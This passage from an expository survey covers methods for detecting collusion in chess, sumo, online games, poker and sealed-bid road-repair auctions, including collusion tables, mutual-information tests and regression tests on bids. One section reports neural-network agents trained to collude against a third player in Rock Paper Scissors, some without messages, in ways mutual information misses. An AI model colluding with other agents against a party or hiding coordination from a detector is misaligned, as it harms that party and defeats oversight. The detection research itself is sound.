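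Moul and Nye also simulated the five Candidates tournaments of the period, which helped decide who could challenge for the world title. Soviet players won all five, which had a 60% chance if they colluded and a 25% chance if they did not. That is weak evidence by itself. Someone who first thought collusion and honest play equally likely should now put the probability of collusion at 60/(60 + 25), or about 71%. Most of the evidence for collusion therefore has to come from the pattern of draws. Even if the Soviet players did collude, the wrong player did not necessarily win. The grandmaster Larry Evans, quoted by ChessBase, thought that Fischer was not yet good enough in 1962.

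Neither test would work in the other sport. The sumo test needs a point in the ranking where one more win is worth far more than usual. The chess test needs draws and a group of suspects the investigator can name in advance, in this case by nationality.

### The detectors compared

| Game | Record needed | Sign of collusion | Assumption about honest play | Where the method fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
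| Bridge | All bids, plays and hands | A decision that only the partner's cards justify | Players follow known conventions at a known level of skill | Games without hidden information |
| Shooter | Hits between each pair of players | Few hits on each other | Players do not spare particular opponents | Team modes, or games without targeted attacks |
| Risk | Attacks, armies and territories in each round | Few attacks on each other | Players spread attacks over their opponents | Where attacks can be favours, or players cannot reach each other |
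| Battle royale | Landing spots, final ranks, shared matches and past teammates | Landing close, finishing close and meeting often | Nearly all pairs are honest, and random matching keeps most apart | Small leagues, or games where many players collude |
| Sumo | Results and current standings | A loss to an opponent who needs the win | Need alone does not explain who wins | Contests in which every win is worth about the same |
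| Chess | Results, ratings and nationality | Draws within the group | Players compete equally hard against everyone | Games without draws, or groups unknown in advance |

### Why detectors stay specialised

Most detectors are built for one kind of game mainly because the rules determine what counts as a favour. Laasonen and Smed, for example, borrowed some of their clustering methods from research on stock markets. Traders who collude trade heavily with each other, so the original methods identified groups with many internal links. Colluding players in a shooting game rarely hit each other, so Laasonen and Smed redefined closeness to mean few hits. The mathematics carried over easily, but using the original definition would have grouped the players who fought each other most.

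An Isolation Forest accepts any list of numbers, but someone still has to choose the inputs for each game, and most of the knowledge about collusion goes into that choice. In its patent *Detecting Collusion in Online Games*, Electronic Arts describes the same general approach, with friend lists, messages, locations and damage among the possible inputs. The company says the approach is not limited to fighting or shooting games, but a patent is not a test of whether it works in others.

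Confirmed colluders are also rare in the data. Greige and colleagues note that most detectors learn from large sets of labelled examples, which game companies often lack. They add that such detectors can miss new forms of collusion because they learn from what past colluders did. Their own method relies on the designers' knowledge of how colluders act, which they used to choose its features, so they overstate when they say it makes no assumption about players' behaviour. It might miss two teams that land far apart and help each other only in the middle of a match. Mazrooei and colleagues tried to avoid relying on known patterns altogether by using a table that records the advantage colluders gain, however they gain it.

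Without shared data, researchers can hardly test whether a method works in other games. Results in sumo and chess are public, so economists with no connection to either sport could study them. Operators of online games keep most of their records private. The site that Knudsen used published histories only for games in which everyone could see the whole board, so for other games he depended on players willing to share their logs. Yan called for a common set of bridge records on which research teams could compare their detectors, and suggested starting with an experiment in which some pairs cheat on request. Laasonen and Smed avoided the problem by using artificial players, but nobody knows how closely these resemble people.

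The risk of false accusations is another reason to build a detector for one kind of game. An operator who bans players needs evidence that a human reviewer can check, and what convinces a reviewer depends on the game. The designers who worked with Greige and colleagues needed about three minutes to check an obvious case, and much longer for a doubtful one. They estimated that the game had about 500 colluders a month and received about 2,000 reports from suspicious players. A general score that flagged thousands more pairs without an explanation would add to their work. A short list of pairs that keep landing and finishing together is much easier to use.

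Tailoring a detector to one game can also make it better at finding collusion. Duggan and Levitt write that the details of corruption, the data and the telltale patterns "will all vary from one application to the next". They cite Porter and Zona's 1993 study of construction firms that bid for state highway contracts. The firms met before the auction and chose one firm to bid seriously, while the others put in higher bids. An investigator who knows this scheme can check whether the losing bids look like real attempts to win. A cartel whose members took turns staying away from the auction would leave no such bids to check. In sumo, fixed bouts are a small share of a tournament and easy to miss, but an investigator who knows the sport can look at wrestlers who need one more win on the last day, among whom the effect is large.

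The drawback of this precision is that colluders can learn what the detector looks for and avoid it. Players who go easy on each other can exchange a few shots, and two colluding battle royale teams can land further apart. Yan expects skilled bridge cheats to disguise their bids once they know the method, and considers this a problem for every collusion detector. The problem is less serious when the disguise removes the benefit of colluding. In Pakuhaku, colluders who shot at each other often enough to escape detection also lost their advantage in wins. A bridge pair may keep more of its advantage by using its secret knowledge only on the few hands where it matters most and where the pair can explain the bid.

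## Can collusion be measured by who gains from whose moves?

Colluders can change their habits to escape a detector, but they can only profit through moves that hurt the outsiders. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore estimate how each player's moves affect everyone's expected winnings, record the estimates in a collusion table, and look for pairs of players whose moves benefit the pair.

### How a collusion table works

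The table depends on a value function, V_j(h), which is the amount player j can expect to win by the end of the hand, given the history h. The history includes every move so far and every card dealt, including private cards. Once the hand is over, V_j is what j won or lost.

Suppose A is about to raise. Before the raise, the value function assigns +2 chips to A, −3 to B and +1 to C. Afterwards it assigns +1 to A, 0 to B and −1 to C. The raise therefore lowered A's value by one chip and C's by two, and increased B's by three.

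The collusion table adds up such changes over a whole hand. The effect of player k's moves on player j is

C(j, k) = Σ [V_j(ha) − V_j(h)]

where the sum covers every history h at which k had to move, and ha is the same history with k's move a added. Mazrooei and colleagues give this example:

| | A's moves | B's moves | C's moves | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
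| Effect on B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| Effect on C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

The paper prints +2 for the effect of C's moves on A, but its totals and scores work only with +1.

Each column adds up to zero because poker is zero-sum. Each row adds up to the player's result for the hand, apart from any advantage from his seat. A and B both lost chips in this hand, so the results alone give no reason to suspect them. But C won because of the cards, which were worth 45 chips to him. A's moves gained 8 chips for B, B's moves gained 13 for A, and both players' moves hurt C.

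The table also separates the third player's bad play from collusion by the other two. His mistakes go into his own column, so they do not count against the pair that profits from them.

### Scoring a pair

Mazrooei and colleagues compute two scores for each pair from the table. Total Impact adds the four cells that show how the two players' moves affected themselves and each other. For A and B, it is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12. With three players, this also equals the harm the pair's moves did to the outsider, here 5 + 7 = 12.

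Marginal Impact measures how much more two players' moves help each other than they help everyone else. A's moves raised B's result by 8 and lowered C's by 5, a difference of 13. B's moves raised A's result by 13 and lowered C's by 7, a difference of 20. Adding the two differences gives A and B a score of +33. In a larger game, the formula uses the average effect on all the other players instead of the effect on C. The remaining pairs score far lower. A and C get −10 and −14 on the two measures, and B and C get −14 and −19.

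Mazrooei (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, a master's thesis that describes the same method at greater length, adds three scores:

- Mutual Impact counts only what the partners' moves did for each other. For A and B, it is 13 + 8 = 21.
- Minimum Impact takes each partner's effect on the pair's joint winnings and keeps the smaller one. A's moves gained the pair 5 and B's gained it 7, so the score is 5.
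- Differential Total Impact subtracts the highest Total Impact that either partner reaches with anyone else. For A and B, it is 12 − (−10) = 22.

In a three-player zero-sum game, Marginal Impact always equals Total Impact plus Mutual Impact, as in 12 + 21 = 33. A high Marginal Impact therefore does not independently confirm a high Total Impact.

### The poker experiment

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human play with known colluders, so they built artificial players for three-player limit [2-4] Hold'em. This is a short form of Texas Hold'em with two betting rounds and at most four raises in each. Each player gets two private cards before the first round, and three shared cards appear before the second.

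Even this game has about 10^17 possible states, so the programs had to treat similar hands as identical. Strong agents told all starting hands apart and sorted second-round hands into 3,700 groups. Weak agents used only five groups in the first round and 25 in the second. All strategies came from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that plays a game against itself many times and gradually shifts towards the moves that would have earned more.

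Mazrooei and colleagues produced colluders by running the same algorithm with a weight of 0.9 on a partner's winnings. With a weight of 1, the partners would act at random once the outsider had folded, because each would get the same payoff whichever of them won the pot.

Winnings are measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is a bet that one player has to make before the first round. In the paper, the colluders' advantage is 53.08 mbb, but in the thesis that figure is for a weight of 0.99, and the advantage for a weight of 0.9 is 58.69 mbb.

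The advantage depended heavily on where the partners sat. Together they won 101 mbb more than honest players did when they sat in the first and third seats, but only 17 more in the first and second. In the first and third seats, the player in the first seat helped its partner at its own expense. It lost 204 mbb more than an honest player would, while its partner won 305 more, so both profit only because they take turns in the seats.

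The population consisted of a strong and a weak version of seven types of agent:

- Colluder A and Colluder B collude when they meet and play honestly otherwise.
- The non-colluder always plays honestly.
- The defender plays a counter-strategy against a colluding pair and plays honestly otherwise.
- The paranoid agent always plays the counter-strategy.
- The two accidental colluders always favour a neighbour, one the player on its right and the other the player on its left.

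These 14 agents form 364 trios, and each trio played a million hands. Each of the 91 possible pairs appears in 12 trios, and its score is the average over those 12.

Winnings alone would not have reliably distinguished the colluders from honest agents. Over all their games, the strong colluders won about 36 mbb and the honest strong agents about 32. The difference is small partly because each colluder played with its partner at only 12 of its 78 tables.

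Mazrooei and colleagues used two value functions, each built on a base strategy. The value of a position is what each player would win on average if everyone followed the base strategy for the rest of the hand. Version A used the strategy of the honest strong agent, and version B used a strategy of medium strength that none of the agents played. Both base strategies always took their most likely move. Neither version used knowledge of how the colluders played.

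The colluding pairs came out in these places among the 91:

| Value function and hands per trio | Score | Strong colluders | Weak colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1,000,000 | Total Impact | 1st | 2nd |
| A, 1,000,000 | Marginal Impact | 2nd | 3rd |
| B, 1,000,000 | Total Impact | 1st | 4th |
| B, 1,000,000 | Marginal Impact | 2nd | 3rd |
| B, 100,000 | Total Impact | 1st | 4th |
| B, 100,000 | Marginal Impact | 1st | 3rd |

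The two colluding pairs and two pairs of accidental colluders took the top four places in every ranking. There was a clear gap below them. With version A, for example, Total Impact fell from 34.9 mbb for the fourth pair to 9.2 for the fifth. The order within the top four means less, because the pairs in second to fourth place on that list were less than 4 mbb apart and the reported margin of error is about 15.

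If the accidental colluders count as honest, the AUROC is 1 in the first row of the table and about 0.99 in the others. These figures are excellent, but they come from only two colluding pairs, both created by the same algorithm.

The smaller sample is also larger than it looks, because each pair's score combined 100,000 hands from each of 12 tables, for a total of 1.2 million. Mazrooei and colleagues point out that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year, which makes 100,000 hands seem realistic. But at 400,000 hands a year, two professionals would need three years to play 1.2 million hands together, even if they shared a table for every hand.

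### Accidental and deliberate colluders

With the full data, the strong and the weak agent that always help the player on their right had the highest Marginal Impact of any pair in both versions, although they did not intend to collude. The table below shows the four leading pairs under version A. It also shows their joint winnings at shared tables, from Mazrooei's thesis, and the joint winnings of an honest pair of the same strength. All figures are in mbb.

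| Pair | Total Impact | Marginal Impact | Joint winnings | Comparable honest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 100.6 | 109.2 | +86.4 | +38.9 |
| Weak colluders | 38.6 | 45.4 | +24.0 | −14.2 |
| Accidental, strong and weak, both helping right | 37.5 | 119.6 | −28.9 | +12.0 |
| Accidental, both strong, one helping left and one right | 34.9 | 21.9 | +17.4 | +38.9 |

The accidental pair led the Marginal Impact ranking because the two players' moves added a lot to each other's winnings. Its Mutual Impact was 82 mbb, compared with 8.6 for the strong colluders. The deliberate colluders barely enriched each other directly. They gained by taking from the outsider, mostly through moves that raised the winnings of the colluder who made them. Mutual Impact alone was therefore a poor detector, ranking the strong colluders ninth and the weak ones 17th.

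Minimum Impact requires both partners to help the pair, so the accidental pair that topped the Marginal Impact ranking fell out of the top five. The two deliberate pairs came first and third, and the other accidental pair came second. Differential Total Impact also ranked the strong colluders first, but it put the right-helping accidental pair just ahead of the weak colluders.

The last two columns separate the deliberate pairs from the accidental ones more clearly than any of the scores. Both deliberate pairs won much more than comparable honest pairs, and both accidental pairs won less. The payoff definition of collusion requires both partners to gain, so the accidental pairs do not count as colluding if the baseline is honest agents of the same strength. Mazrooei and colleagues do not make this comparison and would leave such cases to a human expert. A poker site could not make the same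 comparison directly, because it would not know which honest pair to compare a suspicious one with, but it could compare each suspect's results with and without the partner.

### Weak colluders who lose money

The weak colluders lost about 11.5 and 11.9 mbb over all their games, less than the honest weak agent, which lost 14.8. They made a combined profit at the tables where they met, but ranked only 11th among pairs by joint winnings. Nine of the ten pairs ahead of them were strong agents that were not colluding with each other.

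Total Impact moved the weak colluders up to second place by removing most of the effect of skill. For instance, the strong non-colluder and the strong defender won 38.9 mbb together, but their Total Impact was only 2.5, because most of their winnings did not come from moves that hurt the third player more than the base strategy would have. An investigator who looked only at winnings would have suspected this pair before the weak colluders.

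The method failed with even weaker colluders, which appear only in Mazrooei's thesis. These agents could do little more than tell good cards from bad ones. When they played together, they lost 19 mbb and ranked 60th by joint winnings. None of the five scores detected them. Mazrooei compares them to beginners who try to collude and only harm each other.

Whether this is a serious failure depends on the operator's goal. A pair whose collusion doesn't work is not an urgent problem if the goal is to protect other players' money. But an operator who wants to ban everyone who tries to collude will also need other evidence, such as messages, because a method based on gains will miss those who collude badly.

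### How much depends on the value function?

The base strategy is the honest baseline. If a player follows it exactly, her moves don't change anyone's expected winnings on average, because the value function already accounts for those moves. The table therefore measures how far players depart from the base strategy and who benefits.

This can clear honest players who attack the leader if the base strategy does the same, because their attacks then add nothing to the table. But if the base strategy ignores the lead, every such attack appears to help the leader's other rivals. Likewise, if the base strategy never bluffs in the four-card poker game, Ben's harmless-looking bluffs will appear to help Cara at Ann's expense, even though they are part of an equilibrium.

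Mazrooei also tested a much cruder base strategy, in which everyone calls for the rest of the hand. With three honest agents at the table, each agent's moves appeared to gain it 332 to 572 mbb and to lose the others up to 359 mbb. With a CFR strategy as the base, no value for three honest agents was more than about 1.5 mbb from zero. The cruder strategy exaggerates the effect of ordinary good play. If a player folds a hopeless hand, for example, his expected winnings jump because the earlier estimate was based on him paying to stay in until the end.

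Because of these errors, in two matches between the strong colluders and an honest opponent, Total Impact was highest for the pair made up of one colluder and the opponent. Only Minimum Impact was highest for the colluding pair, and by a small margin. The 2013 paper does not mention these matches. It concludes that the method is robust to the choice of value function, but both of its value functions came from the same algorithm. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that the base strategy must resemble competent play but need not be the best available.

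Similar value functions have a better guarantee when researchers use them for their original purpose, judging a single player. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) explains how to subtract the part of a player's winnings that came from good cards. Because the odds of each card are public, this correction averages zero for any value function fixed beforehand. A bad value function makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

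The guarantee covers a player's total winnings, but not the way a collusion table divides them among the other players. In the always-call table, for example, the first row adds up to −94.9 mbb, close to the 94.7 mbb that an honest player in the first seat lost in Mazrooei's other tests, but the separate cells are useless for finding colluders. Burch and colleagues add that an unbiased estimate stops players from improving their rating by adapting to the method. But colluders who knew the value function might be able to exploit its errors to hide some of their gains.

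Investigators can also mislead themselves by adjusting the value function after seeing the data. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took 10,000 published hands between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals and adjusted the value function until it gave the result they wanted. One version had all 14 players winning more than 2,000 mbb, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Other versions could make any given player appear to have won, or to have lost, with extreme statistical significance. They conclude that researchers must fix the value function before seeing the data. They did not test collusion tables, but an investigator with the same freedom could probably make a chosen pair appear to be colluding.

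This warning applies to PIVAT, one of Mazrooei's own proposals. PIVAT would learn the value function from records of the players under investigation, choosing the function that makes the cells vary least from hand to hand. Such a function might suit human players better than a computed strategy. But an operator would have to learn it from separate hands, and if those hands included many colluders, collusive play might be built into the function as normal. The thesis works out the mathematics but does not test the idea.

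Learned value functions may also help less when there are more players. According to Kim and Sandholm, an earlier method that learns them to evaluate a single player cut the standard deviation of the results by up to 62% in two-player limit poker, but by only 18% in the six-player version. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the method would need at best about one-seventh of the original number with two players and about two-thirds with six.

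Neural networks might give better value estimates. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68% when its values came from a small CFR agent. It was even more effective with DeepStack, a two-player poker program that estimates values with neural networks. However, AIVAT's extra precision depends on knowing how at least one of the players chooses moves. An operator may know this for a computer program, but not for a human suspect. Without that knowledge, AIVAT corrects only for luck, which a collusion table already lists in its own column. Nobody seems to have tested a collusion table with neural value estimates.

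### Does the method suit any sequential game?

Mazrooei and colleagues argue that their method applies equally to any sequential game because it uses no hand-picked features and no human description of collusion. The formula itself contains nothing specific to cards or bets, but someone has to build a value function for each game, and that function has to include the knowledge that other detectors put into their features.

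To measure collusion by who gains from whose moves, an operator needs exact rules, known payoffs and a strategy that plays the game well. Poker is unusually convenient in all three respects. A battle royale game also has rules, but its state includes the position and equipment of every player on a large map, and a value function would have to estimate each team's prospects from all this many times a minute. In a financial market, an investigator may not know what a trader stands to gain, because the trader may hold other investments elsewhere. The same difficulty led Rose and colleagues to define collusion without payoffs.

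Also, if the game is not zero-sum, a high Total Impact no longer implies that an outsider lost, because two players may raise their joint winnings without taking anything from the others. An operator would have to check the outsiders' rows separately.

Simultaneous moves cause another difficulty, as the coordination game from Bavly and Peretz shows. Suppose everyone flips a coin to choose a move in the base strategy, so player 3 expects to lose 1/4. Players 1 and 2 instead coordinate on (T, L) or (B, R). To build the table, an investigator has to list these simultaneous moves in some order. If he lists player 1 first, T leaves player 3's expected loss at 1/4, and player 2's L then raises it to 1/2. He would therefore attribute all the harm to player 2, but he would attribute it all to player 1 if he reversed the order.

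Total Impact is 1/4 in both cases, which equals the amount coordination adds to player 3's loss. It would average zero if the partners flipped separate coins, so it detects coordination that isn't visible in either partner's moves alone. Minimum Impact, which did well in the poker experiment, is zero here because one partner always appears to contribute nothing. Total Impact would also be 1/4 if player 1 had settled on T and player 2 on L without any agreement.

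The evidence for the claim comes from a single small game. The colluders were programs trained to raise their joint winnings, which is very close to what Total Impact measures, and the same algorithm produced the agents and the value functions. Humans may collude only in some hands, or play so unlike any computed strategy that their ordinary errors hide the effect. Mazrooei also expects that human records could be too large to analyse in full, and suggests filtering them first. Filtering would bring back some of the game-specific knowledge that the method was supposed to avoid.

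The scores also apply only to pairs, so a larger colluding group would show up, if at all, as several suspicious pairs. They rank pairs without a fixed threshold, so some pair will always top the list, even if every player on the site is honest.

### Later work

Researchers have cited collusion tables since 2013, but apparently without building new ones. Greige and colleagues cite the paper, but their detector uses placements and shared matches. *Quantifying the Benefit of Card Sharing in Poker*, a student thesis, uses CFR to create colluders who secretly show each other their cards in Pot Limit Omaha, another form of poker. The colluders gain significant advantages, but the thesis leaves detection to future research. Its model could be used to test whether collusion tables also expose this kind of cheating, which Mazrooei and colleagues suspected but did not test.

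*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls for more work on general ways to detect collusion, alongside tests designed for particular settings. Bonjour and colleagues also aimed for a method that does not depend on the game, and they too tested it on poker. Instead of expected winnings, they used the mutual information between players' moves, which an investigator can estimate without a value function.

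## Can collusion be measured by how closely players' moves depend on each other?

When honest players move at the same time, none of them knows what the others will do, so learning one player's move should not help an observer guess another's. If it does help, the players may be coordinating. Mutual information measures how much one move reveals about another, and an investigator can estimate it just by counting moves.

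For moves X and Y, it is again the sum of the separate uncertainties minus the joint one:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. If a player picks each move x with probability p(x), then H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A uniformly random choice among three moves has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two moves taken together.

### Copying a partner in Rock Paper Scissors

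Suppose Ann picks rock, paper or scissors at random and secretly tells Ben her choice. He copies her half the time and otherwise picks at random. He then matches her with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and plays each of the other two moves with probability 1/6. Someone who watched only Ben would see three equally common moves, with an entropy of log₂ 3. Someone who knows Ann's move is less uncertain about Ben's:

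(2/3) log₂ (3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 6 = log₂ 3 − 1/3

The difference is the mutual information, which is exactly 1/3 bit. Other amounts of copying give these values:

| Rounds in which Ben copies | Rounds in which the moves match | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.014 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.085 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.333 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.585 |

If Ben copies half as often, the mutual information falls by much more than half, so light coordination is hard to find.

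Bonjour and colleagues report that mutual information could detect varying levels of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors. They also found it effective in poker, where players move in turn. The formula needs only a list of moves, so it is calculated the same way in any game. But whether a high value means collusion depends on why the moves are related and who benefits.

Copying each other's moves can be a bad way to collude. *Winning at Any Cost* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2021) uses a three-player version of Rock Paper Scissors. If one player beats two opponents who made the same move, she wins 2 points and they each lose 1. If she loses to them, she loses 1 point and they each win half a point. All other outcomes score zero. When two players, Ann and Ben, always make the same random move, the third player wins an average of 1/3 of a point per round, whatever she plays.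 When Ann and Ben always make different moves, she loses an average of 1/6 of a point per round.

The profitable plan in this game is therefore for Ann and Ben never to choose the same move, so an investigator who looked for unusually many matches would miss it. The mutual information between their moves is still log₂ 3 − 1, or 0.585 bits, because Ann's move rules out one of Ben's three options.

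Schlechtinger and colleagues trained neural networks to collude in this way. In one version, a colluder sent its chosen move to its partner before the partner moved. In the other, the partners could not communicate, but the training rewarded both when the third player did badly. In both versions, the colluders began to earn more than the third player after about five training episodes of 300 rounds each. The advantage usually disappeared after about 40 episodes.

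In a few runs without messages, collusion lasted, with one colluder repeating the same move and its partner playing the move that loses to it. If one player always picks rock and the other always picks scissors, neither player's moves vary, so the entropy of each is zero and so is the mutual information between them. An outsider who plays at random still loses an average of 1/6 of a point per round. A collusion table with random play as its baseline would record this loss, but mutual information does not capture it.

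### Groups of three

Checking every pair is not enough when the colluding group is larger. Suppose a game has four players, each of whom picks 0 or 1, and player 4 loses a chip whenever the number of 1s among the other three is even. Players 1 and 2 flip coins. Player 3 knows both results and picks 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, a rule known as exclusive-or. Four combinations are then equally likely:

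| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 4 loses every round, but would lose only half of them if the other players flipped separate coins. Yet each colluder picks 0 and 1 equally often. In any two columns, all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common, so the mutual information is 0 bits for every pair.

The dependence appears only when an investigator examines all three together. Total correlation extends mutual information to larger groups by subtracting the joint entropy from the sum of the separate ones:

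C(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Here the separate entropies add up to 3 bits. Four equally likely combinations have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

Total correlation can be positive even when not everyone in the group takes part. If Ben copies Ann half the time and Cara plays independently, the trio still has a total correlation of 1/3 bit, all of it from Ann and Ben. For three players, the total correlation equals the mutual information between players 1 and 2 plus the mutual information between their joint move and player 3's move. These two terms are 1/3 bit and 0 for Ann, Ben and Cara, and 0 and 1 bit for the exclusive-or group. The number of groups to check grows quickly with the number of players, so searching for an unknown group is a separate problem.

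### How many rounds does an investigator need?

Mutual information can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, random variation can only push the estimate up. In 100 rounds of honest play, some combinations of moves will come up slightly more often than others by chance, and the formula counts this as dependence.

This error averages roughly d/(2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of rounds and d is how many more numbers it takes to describe the players' joint behaviour than to describe each player separately. With three moves each, a pair has nine combinations, whose probabilities take eight numbers to describe because they must add up to 1. Each player alone takes two, so d = 8 − 4 = 4. For a trio, d = 26 − 6 = 20, and for four players, d = 80 − 8 = 72. In 100 honest rounds, chance therefore adds about 0.03 bits for a pair and 0.14 for a trio. For four players the formula gives about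 0.5 bits, though it becomes unreliable when there are almost as many combinations as rounds.

An investigator can subtract the average error, but the error will still vary between honest pairs. About one honest pair in 20 would exceed 0.07 bits after 100 rounds, and about one honest trio in 20 would exceed 0.23. A pair in which one player copies the other half the time should be easy to detect, at 1/3 bit. If that player copies only 10% of the time, the investigator needs about 600 rounds for an 80% chance of catching the pair at a 5% false-alarm rate.

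He needs fewer rounds if he already knows what the colluders' play would look like. As Bavly and Peretz note, total correlation also equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the players' joint behaviour and independent play with the same individual habits. This divergence is the average evidence, in bits, that each round provides for coordinated over independent play. If he raises an alarm when the record is 100 times as probable under collusion as under honest play, he needs log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of evidence. That takes seven rounds for the exclusive-or group, about 20 on average for the half-time copier, and about 470 for the player who copies 10% of the time.

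Another way to reduce the amount of data needed is to merge similar moves, for instance by treating all large bets in poker as one. Bavly and Peretz prove that total correlation cannot rise when each player's moves are merged, so merging creates no dependence where none existed. But it can remove real dependence, for example when two players signal to each other through the exact size of their large bets.

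### Dependence without collusion

Honest players' moves can also depend on each other because they react to the same event. Suppose a bonus appears on the map in half the rounds of a shooter game. Two honest players each run towards the centre with probability 0.9 when it appears and 0.1 when it does not. They decide separately, but they make the same choice in 82% of rounds. The mutual information between their choices is 0.32 bits, almost as much as when Ben copies Ann half the time.

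The investigator can correct for this by conditioning on what everyone can see. This means measuring the mutual information separately for rounds with and without the bonus, then averaging the two results. Within each group of rounds, knowing one player's choice doesn't help predict the other's, so the true value drops to zero.

Habits can produce the same effect. If one player alternates between rock and scissors while another alternates between paper and scissors, only two combinations ever occur, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Learning programs can easily fall into such patterns. In Schlechtinger and colleagues' runs without designated colluders, agents often alternated between two moves. A common check is to shuffle the order of one player's moves many times and test whether the dependence is stronger in the original data than in the shuffled versions. This would wrongly flag the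 two alternating players, because shuffling destroys their alternation as well as any coordination. Conditioning on each player's previous move avoids this error, because that move already determines the player's next one.

In card games, honest players' moves can depend on each other because their cards come from the same deck. Suppose two honest players in the four-card poker game each bet only with card 4. Each bets in a quarter of the hands, but they never both bet, because there is only one 4. The mutual information between their moves is 0.12 bits. A larger deck weakens the dependence. If each player gets one card from a full deck of 52 and bets only with an ace, the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits. Conditioning on public information does not remove this dependence, so the investigator also has to condition on the private cards, which a poker site's operator can do.

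Conditioning on the public situation requires more data because it divides the record into smaller parts. If 100 rounds of Rock Paper Scissors fall into ten public situations, chance adds about 0.29 bits to the measured dependence between two honest players. That is nearly as much as a player produces by copying a partner half the time.

Conditioning on public information can also remove evidence of real collusion. Two partners might agree to attack whenever the clock shows an even minute. Because the clock is public, conditioning on it makes their coordination look like an honest reaction. An investigator should therefore condition only on events that give honest players a reason to change their play, and identifying those events takes knowledge of the game.

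### Road repair auctions

Economists have developed this approach furthest for auctions in which firms submit sealed bids for public contracts and the lowest bid wins. Honest bids tend to rise and fall together because all the firms can see that one job is bigger or more remote than another. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, derive two testable conditions for honest bidding when each firm privately knows its own costs:

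- Conditional independence: once the investigator has accounted for everything the firms publicly know about costs, one firm's bid reveals nothing about another's.
- Exchangeability: only costs affect how a firm bids, not the identity of its rivals. If two firms swapped their cost characteristics, their bidding would swap too.

Colluding firms may violate the first condition when one of them submits a high bid to make the auction look competitive. They may violate the second by bidding less aggressively against each other than against outsiders.

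Bajari and Ye applied both tests to seal coating, a treatment of oil and crushed stone that extends the life of a road. They had 495 contracts awarded in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota from 1994 to 1998, worth $92.8 million in total, with 98 bidding firms. The tests used 450 bids in 138 auctions for which an engineer had estimated the cost of the job. The method had four steps:

1. Divide each bid by the engineer's estimate, so that large and small jobs are comparable.
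2. Use a regression to predict this ratio from the firm's distance to the job, how busy it is, its share of past work in that state, and the distance and spare capacity of its rivals. The regression also adjusts for each auction and for each of the 11 main firms.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual ratio. The remainder, or residual, is the part of the bid that the cost information doesn't explain.
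4. For each pair of main firms that met in at least four auctions, check whether their residuals are correlated and whether their bids respond to the cost variables in the same way.

Four of the 23 pairs failed the independence test at the 5% level, when about one would be expected to fail by chance. The clearest case was firms 2 and 4, whose residuals had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 auctions. Bajari and Ye convert the correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) and multiply it by the square root of the number of auctions minus 3. This gives −4.66 for firms 2 and 4, while honest pairs should fall outside the range from −1.96 to +1.96 only 5% of the time. The other three pairs had bid against each other in only 15, 10 and 7 auctions and, according to people in the industry, worked in different parts of the market.

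The negative correlation means that when firm 2 bid high for its costs, firm 4 tended to bid low, as one would expect if they took turns submitting a serious bid and a phony one. But the regression may produce part of this correlation. It adjusts for each auction, so the residuals in every auction must add up to zero, and if one is high, the others have to be lower. With three honest and equally variable bidders, any two residuals would have a correlation of −0.5 for this reason alone, and the auctions in the sample had 3.3 bidders on average. However, two other pairs that met more than 60 times had correlations of only −0.15 and −0.19, which is evidence against this explanation.

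One pair, firms 2 and 5, failed the exchangeability test, with a p-value of 0.004. If all the pairs were honest and the 23 tests were independent, at least one pair would have a p-value this low about 9% of the time. But the owners of both firms had been punished for rigging bids together in the 1980s, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

The test results depended heavily on the choice of cost variables. Bajari and Ye first left out each firm's share of past work in the state, and many pairs failed both tests. Contractors who were told of the pattern pointed out that a firm has to know the state's rules. Most of the failures disappeared after Bajari and Ye added this variable. The contractors could not suggest a similar explanation for firms 2 and 4 or firms 2 and 5. A price quote from a supplier that only two firms use could also make their honest bids correlated, though the correlation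 would normally be positive.

Bajari and Ye then compared three models: full competition, collusion between firms 2 and 4, and collusion between firms 2 and 5. Each model implies different profit margins for the same bids, because a firm that faces less competition can bid further above its costs. Two experienced bidders had estimated that the median margin was 5% and that only 1% of margins exceeded 15%. The competitive model came closest to these estimates, and its calculated probability was practically 100%.

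This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Both experts worked for firms among the 11 that the study was testing, so firms suspected of colluding may have helped set the baseline for honest bidding. Even the competitive model implied that a tenth of margins exceeded 24%, far above the experts' range. It won because the two collusive models fitted even worse, with a tenth of margins above 34% in one and 58% in the other. Bajari and Ye do not claim to have proved competition, and they treat the two suspicious pairs only as candidates for investigation.

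Bajari and Ye also show that the tests can miss collusion. If all the firms in a market calculate their honest bids and then add 10%, the bids remain independent and exchangeable, but the buyer pays 10% more. If the firms' cost characteristics never vary between auctions, the same bids can always be explained by either competition or a cartel of some of the firms. Bajari and Ye knew of no cartel that had deliberately passed both tests, but a cartel able to do so would be less likely to end up in the court records that economists study.

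### Comparing responses in poker

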